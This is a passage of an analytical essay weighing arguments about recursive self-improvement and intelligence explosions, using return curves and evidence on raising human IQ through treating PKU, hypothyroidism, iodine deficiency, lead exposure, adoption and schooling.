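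The explanation bhauth prefers for human intelligence is that a child's early mental systems build later, more capable ones, which takes time but eventually produces greater ability. Learning to talk is perhaps the most familiar example, since a child who can talk can ask questions and learn other things faster. Another possibility is that humans learn in the same way as other animals but have a better brain design. In that case, bhauth would expect human infants to learn faster from the start, because cleverer adults were usually quicker as children too, but babies take much longer than foals to walk. This slowness doesn't seem to come from signals passing through more layers of neurons, since human reaction times are similar to those of other animals of our size.

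If this is right, self-improvement ends before adulthood, so Caplan's observation that clever adults don't get cleverer doesn't rule it out.

One reader of the essay had a simpler explanation for the long human childhood. Giving birth to a baby with a much larger brain would be deadly, so human brains have to do more of their growing afterwards. That could account for at least some of childhood's length without any self-improvement. Even if bhauth is right, the process stops at roughly the same level in every generation, which looks much more like Chiang's plateau than an explosion.

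The essay offers two hypotheses about what stops it. One is mutational load, the harmful mutations that everybody carries. High intelligence may need an unusually precise set of genes, which new mutations keep disrupting. The other is value drift, a change in what a mind wants as it rebuilds itself. Humans have drifted far from the goals that evolution favoured, and bhauth's examples include people who make model trains instead of just having children. Past some point, such changes would reduce reproductive success more than the extra ability raised it, and natural selection would stop them.

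In a second essay, *human intelligence may be alignment-limited* (2023), bhauth rejects mutational load as an explanation because very clever people have such different minds. Some can't picture objects or remember faces, which would be surprising if intelligence depended on getting one precise design right. This reason seems weak, because many small mutations could lower ability in people whose minds differ in other ways. Bhauth's remaining explanation is value drift, which might show up as falling birth rates and more obsessive hobbies in safe, well-fed countries, though bhauth offers this only as a hypothesis.

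If mutational load is the limit, removing harmful mutations should raise intelligence until none are left. If the limit is value drift, human brains may have stopped short of what they could do because going further wouldn't have helped our genes spread, and people might be happy to go further. But bhauth considers a third possibility, that a mind's original design fixes how many rounds of self-improvement it can go through. A better design would then produce a smarter adult but not an intelligence explosion.

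### Failure below a threshold

The last objection is that all humans may be below the threshold Chiang considers. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet gives some reason to take this seriously. The cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that no human could walk on the Moon.

He also argues that people differ very little compared with how much possible minds could differ. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, and half the population had each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten (½ to the power of ten), too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complicated abilities therefore have to be common to nearly everyone, and even Einstein had much the same mental machinery as other people. If so, the IQ range from 70 to 160 is a very small part of the range of possible intelligence,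 and we shouldn't be surprised if nothing dramatic happens within it.

Carl suggests two ways people might get outside that range. Nobody has all the genetic variants that raise intelligence, and someone who did would be well beyond the cleverest person who has ever lived. A brain with ten times as many neurons would also be far outside human experience. Both are extrapolations from small differences between people, and a brain that large might not work at all.

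The sceptic can accept the point about chimpanzees and still ask why this ability should have a threshold, and why the threshold should be just above human intelligence, which looks like a convenient place to put it. Humans are far more intelligent than chimpanzees and have not made a chimpanzee cleverer, so one very large step up in intelligence was evidently not enough.

Failure so far is also some evidence against the ladder, even if climbing it requires a threshold level of intelligence, because we don't know where that threshold is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the ladder can be climbed at all, and that if it can, the threshold is equally likely to be above or below an IQ of 160. If people would have succeeded by now with a threshold below 160, their failure rules that case out. This leaves 25% for a ladder with a higher threshold against 50% for no ladder, so the chance that the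 ladder can be climbed falls from 50% to 33%. If there was an even chance that lack of access would have held people up anyway, it falls only to 43%. On these invented numbers, Chiang's evidence does count against the ladder, but it counts less the more likely it is that lack of access would have held people up.

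## When repeated improvement levels off and when it runs away

Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion and Chiang's doubts about it both depend on how far one mind can raise another's intelligence. Let f(x) be the highest level to which a person of intelligence x can raise someone else. If a woman at 130 can raise others to at most 100, then f(130) = 100.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defines almost the same function for machines. It gives the highest level of an ability that one system can create in another. The function describes what someone could do, but laws, a lack of money or a lack of interest could stop them from doing all of it. Chalmers treats these obstacles separately, as "defeaters".

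Like Chiang's, the examples below use numbers that look like IQ scores. But these numbers have to stand for amounts of intelligence, which real IQ scores don't.

### Where improvement stops

Suppose that f(100) = 110. Someone at 100 can then produce a person at 110, who can produce a person at f(110), and so on. Improvement continues only while f(x) is greater than x. At a level where f(x) = x, which mathematicians call a fixed point, people can produce their equals but no one smarter, so improvement stops.

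The simplest plateau comes from a discovery that anyone can use. If a nutrient raises children from 100 to 108, and handing it out takes no great intelligence, then f(x) = 108 whether the person handing it out is at 100 or 150. When the children grow up and give the same nutrient to their own children, the result is 108 again, because the extra 8 points don't help them get more out of the nutrient.

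In Chiang's example, a person at 300 can raise others to 200 at most, so f(300) = 200. He adds that people at 200 would be below the threshold for raising anybody, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this. As long as cleverer people are never worse at raising intelligence, somebody at 200 can't do better than somebody at 300, so f(200) is at most 200 and the process stops after one round. The weak point is that f describes one person working alone. A million people at 200 might together find something that the person at 300 missed.

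An explosion that starts only above a certain level needs a curve that is below x for ordinary people and above x for exceptional ones. One example is f(x) = 160 + 1.2(x − 160). Someone at 150 can raise others only to 148, and someone at 160 only to 160. But someone at 170 can raise another person to 172, who can raise the next to 174.4, and then 177.3, with the steps getting bigger each time. The mathematician John von Neumann had a similar idea about machines that build other machines. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes von Neumann's view that the process is "degenerative" below a critical size and can become "explosive" above it.

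On this curve, though, someone below 160, say at 150, can't produce a 151 but might still raise a person from 70 to 100, as long as that person is not unusually hard to help. So our current inability to surpass ourselves would not explain a failure on the lowest steps. For that, believers in an explosion need the stricter threshold that Chiang describes, below which nobody can raise anyone at all. The curve would have to stay near the bottom for everyone alive and then rise sharply above x at some higher intelligence, which is an odd shape to expect without a particular reason.

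Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, puts the critical level much closer to ordinary human intelligence. He suggests that the average person may be just below it, while the scientific community is above it, because science keeps building on its own results. He estimates that research scientists need an IQ of about 140. On a bell curve, some 30 million people now alive would score higher than that, so if 140 were enough, we might expect them to have made some progress in improving brains. Hall's evidence, however, is about scientists improving science rather than their own brains.

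### How much each round adds

Even if people can start to raise their own intelligence, the gains may grow or shrink from one round to the next. Let r be each gain divided by the one before. If the first round adds 10 points and r is 0.5, the second adds 5 and the third 2.5, and the total approaches 20 without passing it. If r is 1, every round adds 10 points. If r is 1.2, the rounds add 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and the total grows faster each round.

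When f is a straight line, r is its slope. For a starting level of 100 and r = 0.5, f(x) = 110 + 0.5(x − 100). This equals x at 120, which is where improvement levels off. For any constant r between 0 and 1, the total gain approaches the first gain divided by (1 − r).

Total points gained when the first round adds 10:

| r | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20 |
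| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 36.4 | 259.6 | no limit |

After three rounds, a process that will level off (r = 0.9) is only about 9 points behind one that will run away (r = 1.2). Real measurements are much rougher, so it would be hard to tell the two apart. Ord argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited stretch can confirm or rule out an explosion.

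A plateau can also be very high. With r = 0.9, people who started at 100 would approach 200, higher than we would expect anyone now alive to score. Even if Caplan is right that each increase would be smaller than the last, repeated improvement could still produce minds unlike any we know.

The total gain can grow without limit even if each round adds less than the last. If each round adds 10 points divided by the round number, the first four rounds add 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 points. The total eventually passes any level, but gaining 100 points takes 12,367 rounds.

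The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion on the grounds that a series of exponentially smaller steps reaches a limit. Chalmers replies in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument defines each step as being at least a certain size. This answers the objection logically, but leaves open whether steps of that size would continue.

### How long each round takes

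If a human round takes thirty years, r = 1 means 10 points every thirty years, or about 33 in a century. Scores would rise in a straight line without levelling off, about as fast as test scores rose over the twentieth century. Even with r = 1.2, it would take 300 years to gain 260 points.

Hanson suggested to Chalmers that the existing rise in IQ scores, together with cultural development, would lead to enormous intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to perhaps 90 points in 300 years. That would exceed any present human but fall short of what he calls superintelligence, which is as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. A steady rise also doesn't have to be recursive, since better food alone might produce one.

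Ord shows that growth depends heavily on the length of each round, which he calls its generation time. If the first round takes 30 years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 60 years, so adding just 10 points per round is enough to pass every finite level by then. If rounds have a minimum length, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gains. A fixed number of points per round then produces linear growth, and a fixed percentage produces exponential growth.

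Engineers may be able to keep shortening each round of improvement for programs, but a round for humans takes a generation because children have to grow up. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, so human intelligence could in principle still grow without limit, though very slowly.

### The helper and the person helped

How much one person can raise another's intelligence depends on how good the helper is and how hard it is to improve someone at that starting level. Chiang's premise that the lower steps are easier is only about the difficulty. It implies that raising someone's IQ from 70 to 100 should be easier than raising it from 300 to 350, whoever is helping. It doesn't imply anything about how much better a helper with an IQ of 300 would be than one with an IQ of 130.

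In a recursive process, the helper's ability and the difficulty of the job change together. If a person with an IQ of 110 manages to produce someone smarter, that person is a better helper but has a harder job in producing the next. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula for machines, which Thorstad discusses, the rate of improvement equals "optimization power" (design effort weighted by its quality) divided by "recalcitrance" (the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence).

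Suppose a first round adds 10 points and makes the helpers twice as effective. If the next step is three times as hard, the second round adds 6.7 points, so r is 0.67. If the next step is one and a half times as hard, the second round adds 13.3 points, so r is 1.33. The steps get harder in both cases, as Chiang's premise says, but the gains shrink in the first case and grow in the second.

Success at the bottom of the ladder would show that present helpers can manage the easy steps, but not that an explosion is possible. Failure there would be a bad sign for the harder steps, unless the helpers lacked something that later ones would have. The difficulty of further improvement might grow faster than intelligence, for the reason behind Pugh's remark about brains. Yampolskiy suggests that the intelligence a mind needs to understand itself could grow exponentially with the mind's complexity,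 though nobody has measured this.

### Reasons to expect the returns to keep up

Chalmers's argument for an explosion rests on the proportionality thesis, which says that whenever designers become more intelligent, the intelligence of what they can design goes up in proportion. If designers at 100 can make a system at 110, then designers who are 10% more intelligent should be able to make one that is 10% better, at 121, and the next would be at 133.1. The gains are 10, 11 and 12.1, so r is 1.1. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 49 rounds, or almost 1,500 years if each round takes thirty years.

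Chalmers names three possible obstacles to runaway improvement. Intelligence may have an upper limit close to ours. Humans may be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. Or returns may diminish. If a 10% increase led to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle, but expects a 10% increase to bring breakthroughs that make the next increase even larger.

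His evidence is the comparison between Turing and an average person. Thorstad doubts that intelligence explains the difference between them. He also objects that the example comes from a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Returns may well have been high then, but one early example can't show that they stay high through many rounds of improvement, as an explosion requires.

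Chalmers himself is less optimistic about an intelligence explosion in people. He thinks an enhanced brain might find further enhancements that we can't, but that a biological brain's speed and structure would eventually limit it, so enhancement would probably be "at best a first stage" of an explosion. He also doubts that we can easily extend biological reproduction to produce cleverer minds, though he allows that genetic engineering might change this.

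In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much a machine gets back each time it uses one improvement to look for the next, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. He proposes that each side of the debate write down the return curve it believes in and say which curves the historical evidence rules out. This would be better than arguing about whether an intelligence explosion is plausible, because someone who thinks the return, r, is 1.2 and someone who thinks it is 0.5 expect different results by the second or third round.

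We can't get a value for r from Yudkowsky's argument about the growth of hominid brains, because no hominid was designing its children's brains. He also doesn't treat the argument as a direct measure of how intelligence grows with brain size. According to Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky has also considered a much more pessimistic case, in which each return is only the logarithm of the investment. With natural logarithms, an investment of 1,000 units would return 6.9, and reinvesting each return would yield 1.9, then 0.7, and then nothing.

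### Reasons to expect them to fall

Hanson's doubts come from economic history. Some tools help improve one another, and occasionally a group of them gets better very quickly. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he argues that these bursts usually end soon. By his count, at most three in human history have been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

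Hanson's best example of repeated improvement that leveled off is the work of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, decades before most people used them. Yet the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thinks a few more key insights wouldn't have saved the project, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

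Yudkowsky answers that much depends on how quickly a group's output feeds back into its own ability. This seems a fair reply about Engelbart, whose engineers had better screens but were no more intelligent than before. It would be less useful for explaining why a drug or genetic change that made researchers more intelligent had failed to set off runaway improvement, because that change would feed back into their ability directly.

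Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The fish that bite easily are caught first, and each later one takes longer to catch. Besides drug development, his examples include farming. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen, but the industry kept doubling the chips' capacity about every two years by putting vastly more money and people into the research. So falling productivity per researcher doesn't have to mean r is below 1, if the effort grows fast enough. Thorstad is right that no industry can keep increasing its effort like this indefinitely. Raising intelligence would have to improve the researchers themselves enough to offset the falling productivity,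 and the chip industry's record doesn't show whether it would.

Without new ideas, the gains from repeated self-improvement can collapse almost immediately, as they do for Chiang's compiler. In a similar example from Yampolskiy, a program becomes 20% more efficient the first time it optimizes its own code and 3% more efficient the second time, then stops improving after a few more rounds.

### When the scale decides the answer

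The computer scientist Ed Felten uses chess to argue that growing intelligence might produce disappointing returns. In a post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, he shows that chess programs' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, although computing power and algorithm quality grew exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, he says, each machine will be only slightly better than the last at designing its successor, and intelligence will grow at barely more than a steady rate.

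The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player 100 rating points ahead of an opponent is expected to score 64% in their games. Some readers replied that steady growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten concedes that a different scale, which he calls ExpElo and which compares players by the ratio of their ratings instead of the difference, would make exactly the same predictions about who wins.

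Chess programs had been gaining about 50 Elo points a year. If each year is a round, each gain is about the same size as the last on the Elo scale, so r is about 1. But gaining 50 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33. Measured in odds, each year's gain is therefore about a third larger than the last, and r is about 1.33. Whether the progress counts as steady or runaway depends on the scale.

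Felten prefers Elo because chess officials chose it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US federation uses equal Elo intervals to divide human players into classes. Ord regards the odds of winning as more fundamental and Elo as merely their logarithm. There may be no fact about which measure is right, and the problem is at least as hard for intelligence in general. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, so he limits it to measures that match our intuitive sense of how large a difference is.

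Some conclusions stay the same when the scale changes. Whether f(x) is greater than x depends only on who is more intelligent than whom, so the answer is the same on any scale that keeps people in the same order. A real limit on ability also remains a limit on any such scale. In chess, the limit is perfect play. Felten reports an estimate that perfect play would have an Elo rating of about 3600, only 100 or 200 points above the best programs of the time. He therefore expected progress to level off within a few years on either scale.

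### Four questions for the evidence

1. **Can people raise low scores?** This tests Chiang's claim about the bottom of the ladder. If they can, he is wrong about that, but f(x) may still be no higher than 100, because repairing harm may do nothing for anyone healthy.

2. **Can people raise normal scores?** A method that takes healthy people from 100 to 110 would be an enhancement, and much better evidence that the ladder continues upwards. It still wouldn't show that anyone can produce a mind above the present human range.

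3. **Do gains produce better improvers?** If people who gain 10 points are no better at finding the next method, the curve is flat and each discovery pays off only once. The gain has to reach the abilities that research on intelligence needs, which a rise in test scores alone doesn't guarantee.

4. **Does each round yield less than the last?** Answering this takes at least two rounds and a better measure than IQ points. It would be more informative to compare what people at each level can do, including how much sooner they find the next way to raise intelligence.

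## Can very low scores be raised? Diet, poisons, disease and adoption

Some diseases and kinds of deprivation lower a child's IQ by 30 points or more, and people have learned to prevent or treat several of them. These are the obvious tests of Chiang's claim that nobody has raised anyone's IQ from 70 to 100.

Successfully treating a newborn who would otherwise have grown up with an IQ of 50 is prevention. Nobody's score goes up, because the child never scores 50. Treating an eight-year-old whose score later rises from 50 to 80 is repair, which moves a person up the scale, as in Chiang's example. Neither is enhancement, which would raise a healthy person's score.

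### Phenylketonuria

People with phenylketonuria, or PKU, inherit a fault that stops their bodies from breaking down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. If they eat normally, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and poisons the brain. *Psychiatric and Cognitive Aspects of Phenylketonuria* describes damage to myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, and to the branches through which neurons receive signals, at an age when both should be developing. By age two, children with PKU on a normal diet have an average IQ of about 50.

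Prevention is simple in principle. A nurse pricks the baby's heel in the first week or two of life, and a laboratory measures the phenylalanine in the blood. If the level is too high, the child goes on a diet very low in phenylalanine. The same review describes a follow-up of 121 patients, in which 97.7% of those diagnosed early had a normal IQ, compared with 25% of those diagnosed late.

Doctors used to tell families that the diet was useless after infancy. Richard Koch, a paediatrician in Los Angeles, recommended it anyway. Schuett (2000), in a newsletter for families, reports on 28 of his late-diagnosed patients who had kept to the diet since diagnosis. Their average IQ was 44 at diagnosis and 73 at follow-up. The 12 who had controlled their phenylalanine best averaged 82, and the 7 with poor control averaged 61. Among six people who never had the diet, average IQ fell from 43 at about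 the age of four to 18 in adulthood.

A rise of 29 points is almost as large as Chiang's step from 70 to 100, though it starts lower. It also seems to have mattered outside the tests, since nine of the 28 had jobs and six were at college.

This was a follow-up of one doctor's patients, not a randomised trial. Families may have been more likely to persist with a difficult diet if they saw it working, and abler patients may have found it easier to follow, so good control would partly be a result of higher intelligence. Nearly all the people who were never treated lived in institutions, which can also lower scores. Some people with PKU escape disability even without early treatment, for unknown reasons. *Can untreated PKU patients escape from intellectual disability?* found 59 published cases of people who had no treatment before the age of seven and still had an IQ of at least 80. But such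 people would have scored well before starting the diet too, so they can't explain a gain of 29 points.

Other evidence suggests that damage gets harder to repair with age. *The complete European guidelines on phenylketonuria* says that lost IQ can return, mainly in the first four to six years of life, with one report of recovery in an eight-year-old. The Doctor's Channel's *Phenylalanine restricted diet may benefit adults with PKU* describes a randomised trial in severely disabled adults, in which the diet cut blood phenylalanine by about two thirds. Carers noticed good behaviour more often, but scores on the standard behaviour scales did not change significantly.

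### Congenital hypothyroidism

About one newborn in 2,000 to 4,000 has congenital hypothyroidism (Rastogi and LaFranchi, *Congenital hypothyroidism*, 2010). The thyroid gland is usually missing, too small or in the wrong place, and the baby doesn't make enough of the hormone that the growing brain needs. Some of the mother's hormone crosses the placenta, which partly protects the brain until birth. It also makes the disease hard to spot, because most of these babies look healthy at first. They are quiet, may sleep through the night, and often have jaundice that is slow to clear.

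Laboratories can detect the disease from a newborn's blood, either by a low level of thyroid hormone or by a high level of the brain's signal for the gland to make more. The treatment is a daily tablet of the missing hormone, which parents crush and mix with milk. Starting treatment quickly matters far more than it does with PKU. The table compares hypothyroid children treated in Pittsburgh before screening began with Koch's PKU patients.

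| Disease | Start of treatment | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothyroidism | Before 3 months | 89 |
| Hypothyroidism | 3 to 6 months | 71 |
| Hypothyroidism | After 6 months | 54 |
| PKU | By 18 months | 96 |
| PKU | 2 to 3½ years | 80 |
| PKU | 4 to 7 years | 80 |

Screening has nearly eliminated the worst outcomes where it exists. *Newborn Screening for Congenital Hypothyroidism in Japan* reports that before screening, 43% of patients had IQs below 75 even after treatment. The first national survey of screened children, in 1991, found an average IQ of 97.5. Doctors later raised the starting dose and began treatment within two weeks of birth, and by 2003 the averages for children aged one to five were between 104 and 107.

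Only about a third of the world's babies get this test. Algeria has no national screening programme. *The Burden of Congenital Hypothyroidism Without Newborn Screening* (Djermane, Ouarezki and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 288 Algerian children with the disease. Only 28% had started treatment within 30 days of birth. The 47 who took an IQ test averaged 86, and those diagnosed later tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.48).

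Nearly all of this is prevention. There is little evidence that low scores can be raised later. The best evidence here comes from 11 of the Algerian children, who took a second test at a median age of eight. Five of them had risen to 85 or above. This is weak evidence, because the group is small, young children's scores are unstable, and people do better on tests they have taken before.

### Iodine

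The thyroid needs iodine to make its hormones, so a shortage of iodine in the local food can cause the same harm across a whole district that a faulty gland causes in one child. *Can Nutrients and Dietary Supplements Potentially Improve Cognitive Performance Also in Esports?* reviews how too little iodine reduces hormone production, which leaves the developing brain smaller. The most severe form of the damage, cretinism, mainly begins in the womb, when the mother is deficient in iodine.

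Estimates of iodine's effect on IQ vary widely. *The role of nutrition in children's neurocognitive development, from pregnancy through childhood* cites a meta-analysis of 18 studies in which children with enough iodine scored 13.5 IQ points higher than children without. Trials have found much smaller effects. In Albania and New Zealand, researchers gave iodine to mildly deficient children aged 10 to 13, who got better at completing patterns of shapes. The Albanian children also got better at fine movements and at solving visual problems. *Diet and the Developing Brain* covers four studies of adolescents. Three found a rise in nonverbal IQ, but there was little sign of better memory or self-control. In one of the three, some of the comparison group seem to have received iodine too.

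Iodine should matter most during pregnancy, but trials provide little clear evidence on whether supplements taken then help the child. *Iodine status and supplementation in pregnancy* describes a meta-analysis that began with 37 studies and found only two randomised trials similar enough to combine on the children's development, with an inconclusive result. *Effect of Iodine Nutrition During Pregnancy and Lactation on Child Cognitive Outcomes*, a 2025 review, still describes the benefit of supplements as uncertain where the shortage is mild.

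Comparisons of regions may set children whose mothers were severely deficient against children who have had enough iodine since conception. The trials mostly involve milder shortages, partly because withholding iodine from a severely deficient pregnant woman would be unethical. Iodine given for a few months at age twelve also comes too late to prevent most of the harm, which occurs during pregnancy. The trials therefore probably understate what iodine does for a badly deficient population. The regional comparisons probably overstate it, because places without iodine are often remote and poor, with worse schools and food, and a simple comparison doesn't separate the effects of these disadvantages from the effect of iodine.

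Giving iodine to a pregnant woman prevents harm to her child's intelligence. Giving it to schoolchildren in Albania repaired some existing harm, but the gain was small, and as far as we can tell from the averages, no child in that trial went from a score of 70 to 100.

### Lead

The harm from lead increases with exposure, with no clear line between poisoned and healthy children. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) combined seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy until they were between five and ten. An increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, an increase from 10 to 20 with a further 1.9, and an increase from 20 to 30 with another 1.1. The loss per microgram was nearly five times as large in the lowest of these ranges as in the highest.

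*Intelligence gain and social cost savings attributable to environmental lead exposure reduction* applies this curve to children in Flanders and expresses it as a loss of 1.88 IQ points for each doubling of blood lead. Halving a child's blood lead should therefore add 1.88 points, whether it falls from 20 to 10 or from 5 to 2.5. The rule must fail near zero, because it would otherwise predict an infinite IQ for a child with no lead in their blood.

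*Economic Costs of Childhood Lead Exposure in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* estimates that the average blood lead level in Ethiopia was 6.45 µg/dL in 2008. On the curve, lowering it to 2.4 would add about 2.7 IQ points per child. A loss of that size also leaves more people with very low scores. If a population's average falls from 100 to 97.3 and the spread stays the same, the share of people below 70 rises from 2.3% to 3.4%.

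These figures come from observing children, and families exposed to lead differ from other families in many ways. Lanphear and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but adjustment is less reliable than random assignment. Their curve is also evidence only about prevention. Children who grow up with less lead do better, but removing lead from a ten-year-old's body may not restore the lost points.

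There may not be many more poisons like it to remove. Utah and Florida recently stopped adding fluoride to drinking water, citing research that linked fluoride to lower IQs, though most of that research involved far higher doses than Americans drink. In *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course*, Warren, Rumore and colleagues (2026) looked for this link in the records of 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Those who grew up with fluoridated water did no worse on tests at 16 or on later tests up to age 80. Only two of the 45 main comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

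### Neglect, adoption and foster care

Children can also lose many IQ points without any disease or poison. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* explains that, in general, the longer a child stays in an orphanage before adoption, the lower the child's IQ. What happens after children leave is a better test of Chiang's claim.

The French psychologist Michel Duyme and his colleagues used the files of seven adoption agencies to find 65 children who had suffered abuse or neglect as infants and were adopted between the ages of four and six. *Kids adopted late reap IQ increases* (Bower, 1999) reports that their IQs averaged 77 just before adoption, and none was above 86. When retested, mostly at 13 or 14, they averaged 91. Children adopted into low-income homes averaged 86, those in middle-income homes 94 and those in high-income homes 98.

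Part of the gain is probably regression to the mean. A group of children chosen for their low scores will include some who were just having a bad day, and those children will tend to score higher next time even without help. If the two tests correlate at 0.7 and the children come from a population that averages 100, a group that scored 77 should score about 84 on the second test without any help, which would account for half of the 14-point gain.

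Bad luck would not explain why the children in the richest homes finished 12 points ahead of those in the poorest, since both groups should have had about the same amount of it. The agencies may have placed the more promising children with richer families, but the homes probably made some of the difference. Bower also quotes the psychologist John Loehlin, who pointed to other evidence that such gains shrink as children grow up, and the sociologist Linda Gottfredson, who suggested that the children had simply recovered their true IQs after a bad start.

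A trial in Romania, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, answers some of these doubts. In 2001, it recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months. The city had hardly any foster care, so the researchers created and paid for their own. They drew names from a hat to choose the 68 children who would get it, according to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the two groups did not differ significantly in age, size or development at the start.

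The researchers handed the foster care over to the local authorities when the children were four and a half. Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested 95 of them at 18. The foster-care group's IQ averaged 73.5 and the other group's 64.7. The estimated effect is 9 points, but with so few people it could plausibly be from 1 to 17. The gain was largest in verbal comprehension, at 11 points.

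Loehlin's worry about fading gains doesn't seem to apply here. Earlier tests had put the foster children between 5.3 and 8.6 points ahead, so the advantage lasted for almost 14 years after the project ended, whereas the gains from many preschool programmes shrink within a few years. Somers's Vanderbilt University article on an analysis of nearly two decades of the project's data also reports stable benefits into adolescence. The project aimed to improve children's relationships with the adults who looked after them rather than their intelligence. Humphreys and colleagues calculate that better care in early childhood accounts for about half of the effect on IQ.

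The comparison may understate how much living with a family helps a child, because the researchers did not stop anyone from leaving an institution, and some children in the other group later went to live with families too.

Still, the foster children scored about 21 points below Romanians of the same age who had never lived in an institution, whose average was 94.8. Some of that gap may come from poor nutrition or care before birth, which foster parents could not change. The scores are also rough, because the researchers used a children's test that lacked proper norms for 18-year-olds. They chose it because many participants had done so badly on earlier tests. This matters less for the difference between the two groups, since both took the same test.

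The trial also can't show whether foster care repaired earlier harm or only prevented more. The children had already spent much of their lives in institutions when it began, so there was harm to repair. But those who stayed there continued to be neglected, and sparing the foster children that further neglect could explain the whole 9-point difference.

### Does repair count?

Taken literally, Chiang's claim is wrong, or very nearly wrong. Koch's patients gained 29 points on average. None of the French children had scored above 86 before adoption, and those adopted by high-income families later averaged 98. If prevention counts, the evidence is much stronger and the effect larger, since children with PKU who would have had IQs of about 50 now grow up with normal ones.

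If the sceptic is right that these interventions only restore the intelligence people would have had anyway, treated people should reach the level of healthy people but not exceed it. The evidence on hypothyroidism fits this prediction well. Rastogi and LaFranchi cite a review of 51 reports that compared treated children with their siblings or classmates. In 18 reports there was no significant difference, in 33 the treated children scored 5 to 25 points lower, and in none did they score higher. (The Japanese averages of 104 to 107 don't contradict this, because they compare children with test norms, which go out of date, not with their siblings.) Extra hormone isn't a way to raise intelligence above normal either. Higher doses have been associated with higher IQs in children who lack the hormone, but some studies have also linked them to hyperactivity and aggression, and high hormone levels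 to poorer attention at school.

It is less clear what someone "would have had anyway". Before the diet existed, a child with PKU would have had an IQ of around 50 on almost any normal diet. That would have seemed to be her natural level, with an entirely genetic cause. We call the diet a repair because we compare her with other children. If everyone had the same fault, an IQ of 50 on today's scale would be average, and the person who discovered the diet would have made the whole human race more intelligent.

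Each additional unit of lead lowers IQ most at low levels of exposure, which are common among ordinary children, including some who already score 100 or 130. If cleaner air and water raise such a child's score from 100 to 102, a sceptic may call it a repair, but she now scores higher than children like her used to.

The result of a second French adoption study is even harder to describe as repair. Schiff and colleagues compared 32 children, who were given up at birth by poor parents and raised in upper-middle-class families, with 20 of their biological siblings who had stayed with their mothers. The adopted children had an average IQ of 110.6, and the siblings 94.5. The study is small, and the children were not chosen for adoption at random. But an IQ of 94.5 is well within the normal range, so the siblings do not seem to have suffered an injury. If growing up poor itself counts as an injury,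 then almost any improvement would count as a repair, and no result could ever show that people had raised someone's intelligence.

Phenylalanine, thyroid hormone, iodine and lead are all "intelligence knobs" of the kind Chiang doubts exist, ones we can turn without understanding the brain. Thyroid hormone tablets work even though, in most cases of congenital hypothyroidism, doctors don't know why the gland failed to develop. But once the level of any of these substances in the blood is right, adjusting it further doesn't raise intelligence.

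These treatments also do nothing for most people with an IQ of 70. About one person in 44 scores below that, while congenital hypothyroidism affects at most about one in 2,000. Many of the others have no single fault that a doctor could correct. They are at the low end of ordinary variation, just as some healthy people are short. PKU is easy to treat because it has one known cause, so we can learn little from it about how to help people who have no specific disorder. For those people, nothing in the medical evidence contradicts Chiang's claim, and only the effects of better homes, or something like them, give much reason to doubt it.

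## Schooling and early-childhood programmes

Nearly every child in a rich country spends ten years or more in school, including the many who have low test scores but no medically treatable disorder. If school makes these children more intelligent, people have been raising other people's intelligence on an enormous scale without understanding the brain or needing geniuses.

People who stay in education longer score higher on intelligence tests, but they would do so even if school had no effect, because more able children find school easier and leave later. To measure the effect of school itself, researchers have to compare people whose time at school differed for reasons other than ability.

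### What a year of school adds

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 28 studies that tried to measure this effect, with 142 estimates from 42 datasets and more than 600,000 people. They left out preschool programmes and people with dementia or developmental disorders, so their results apply to ordinary education after age six. An extra year of education raised scores by 1 to 5 IQ points, depending on the study design.

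| Comparison | People | Average age at final test | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same childhood score, different length of education | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 |
| Before and after a rise in the school-leaving age | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 |
| Either side of the birthday cutoff for starting school | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 |

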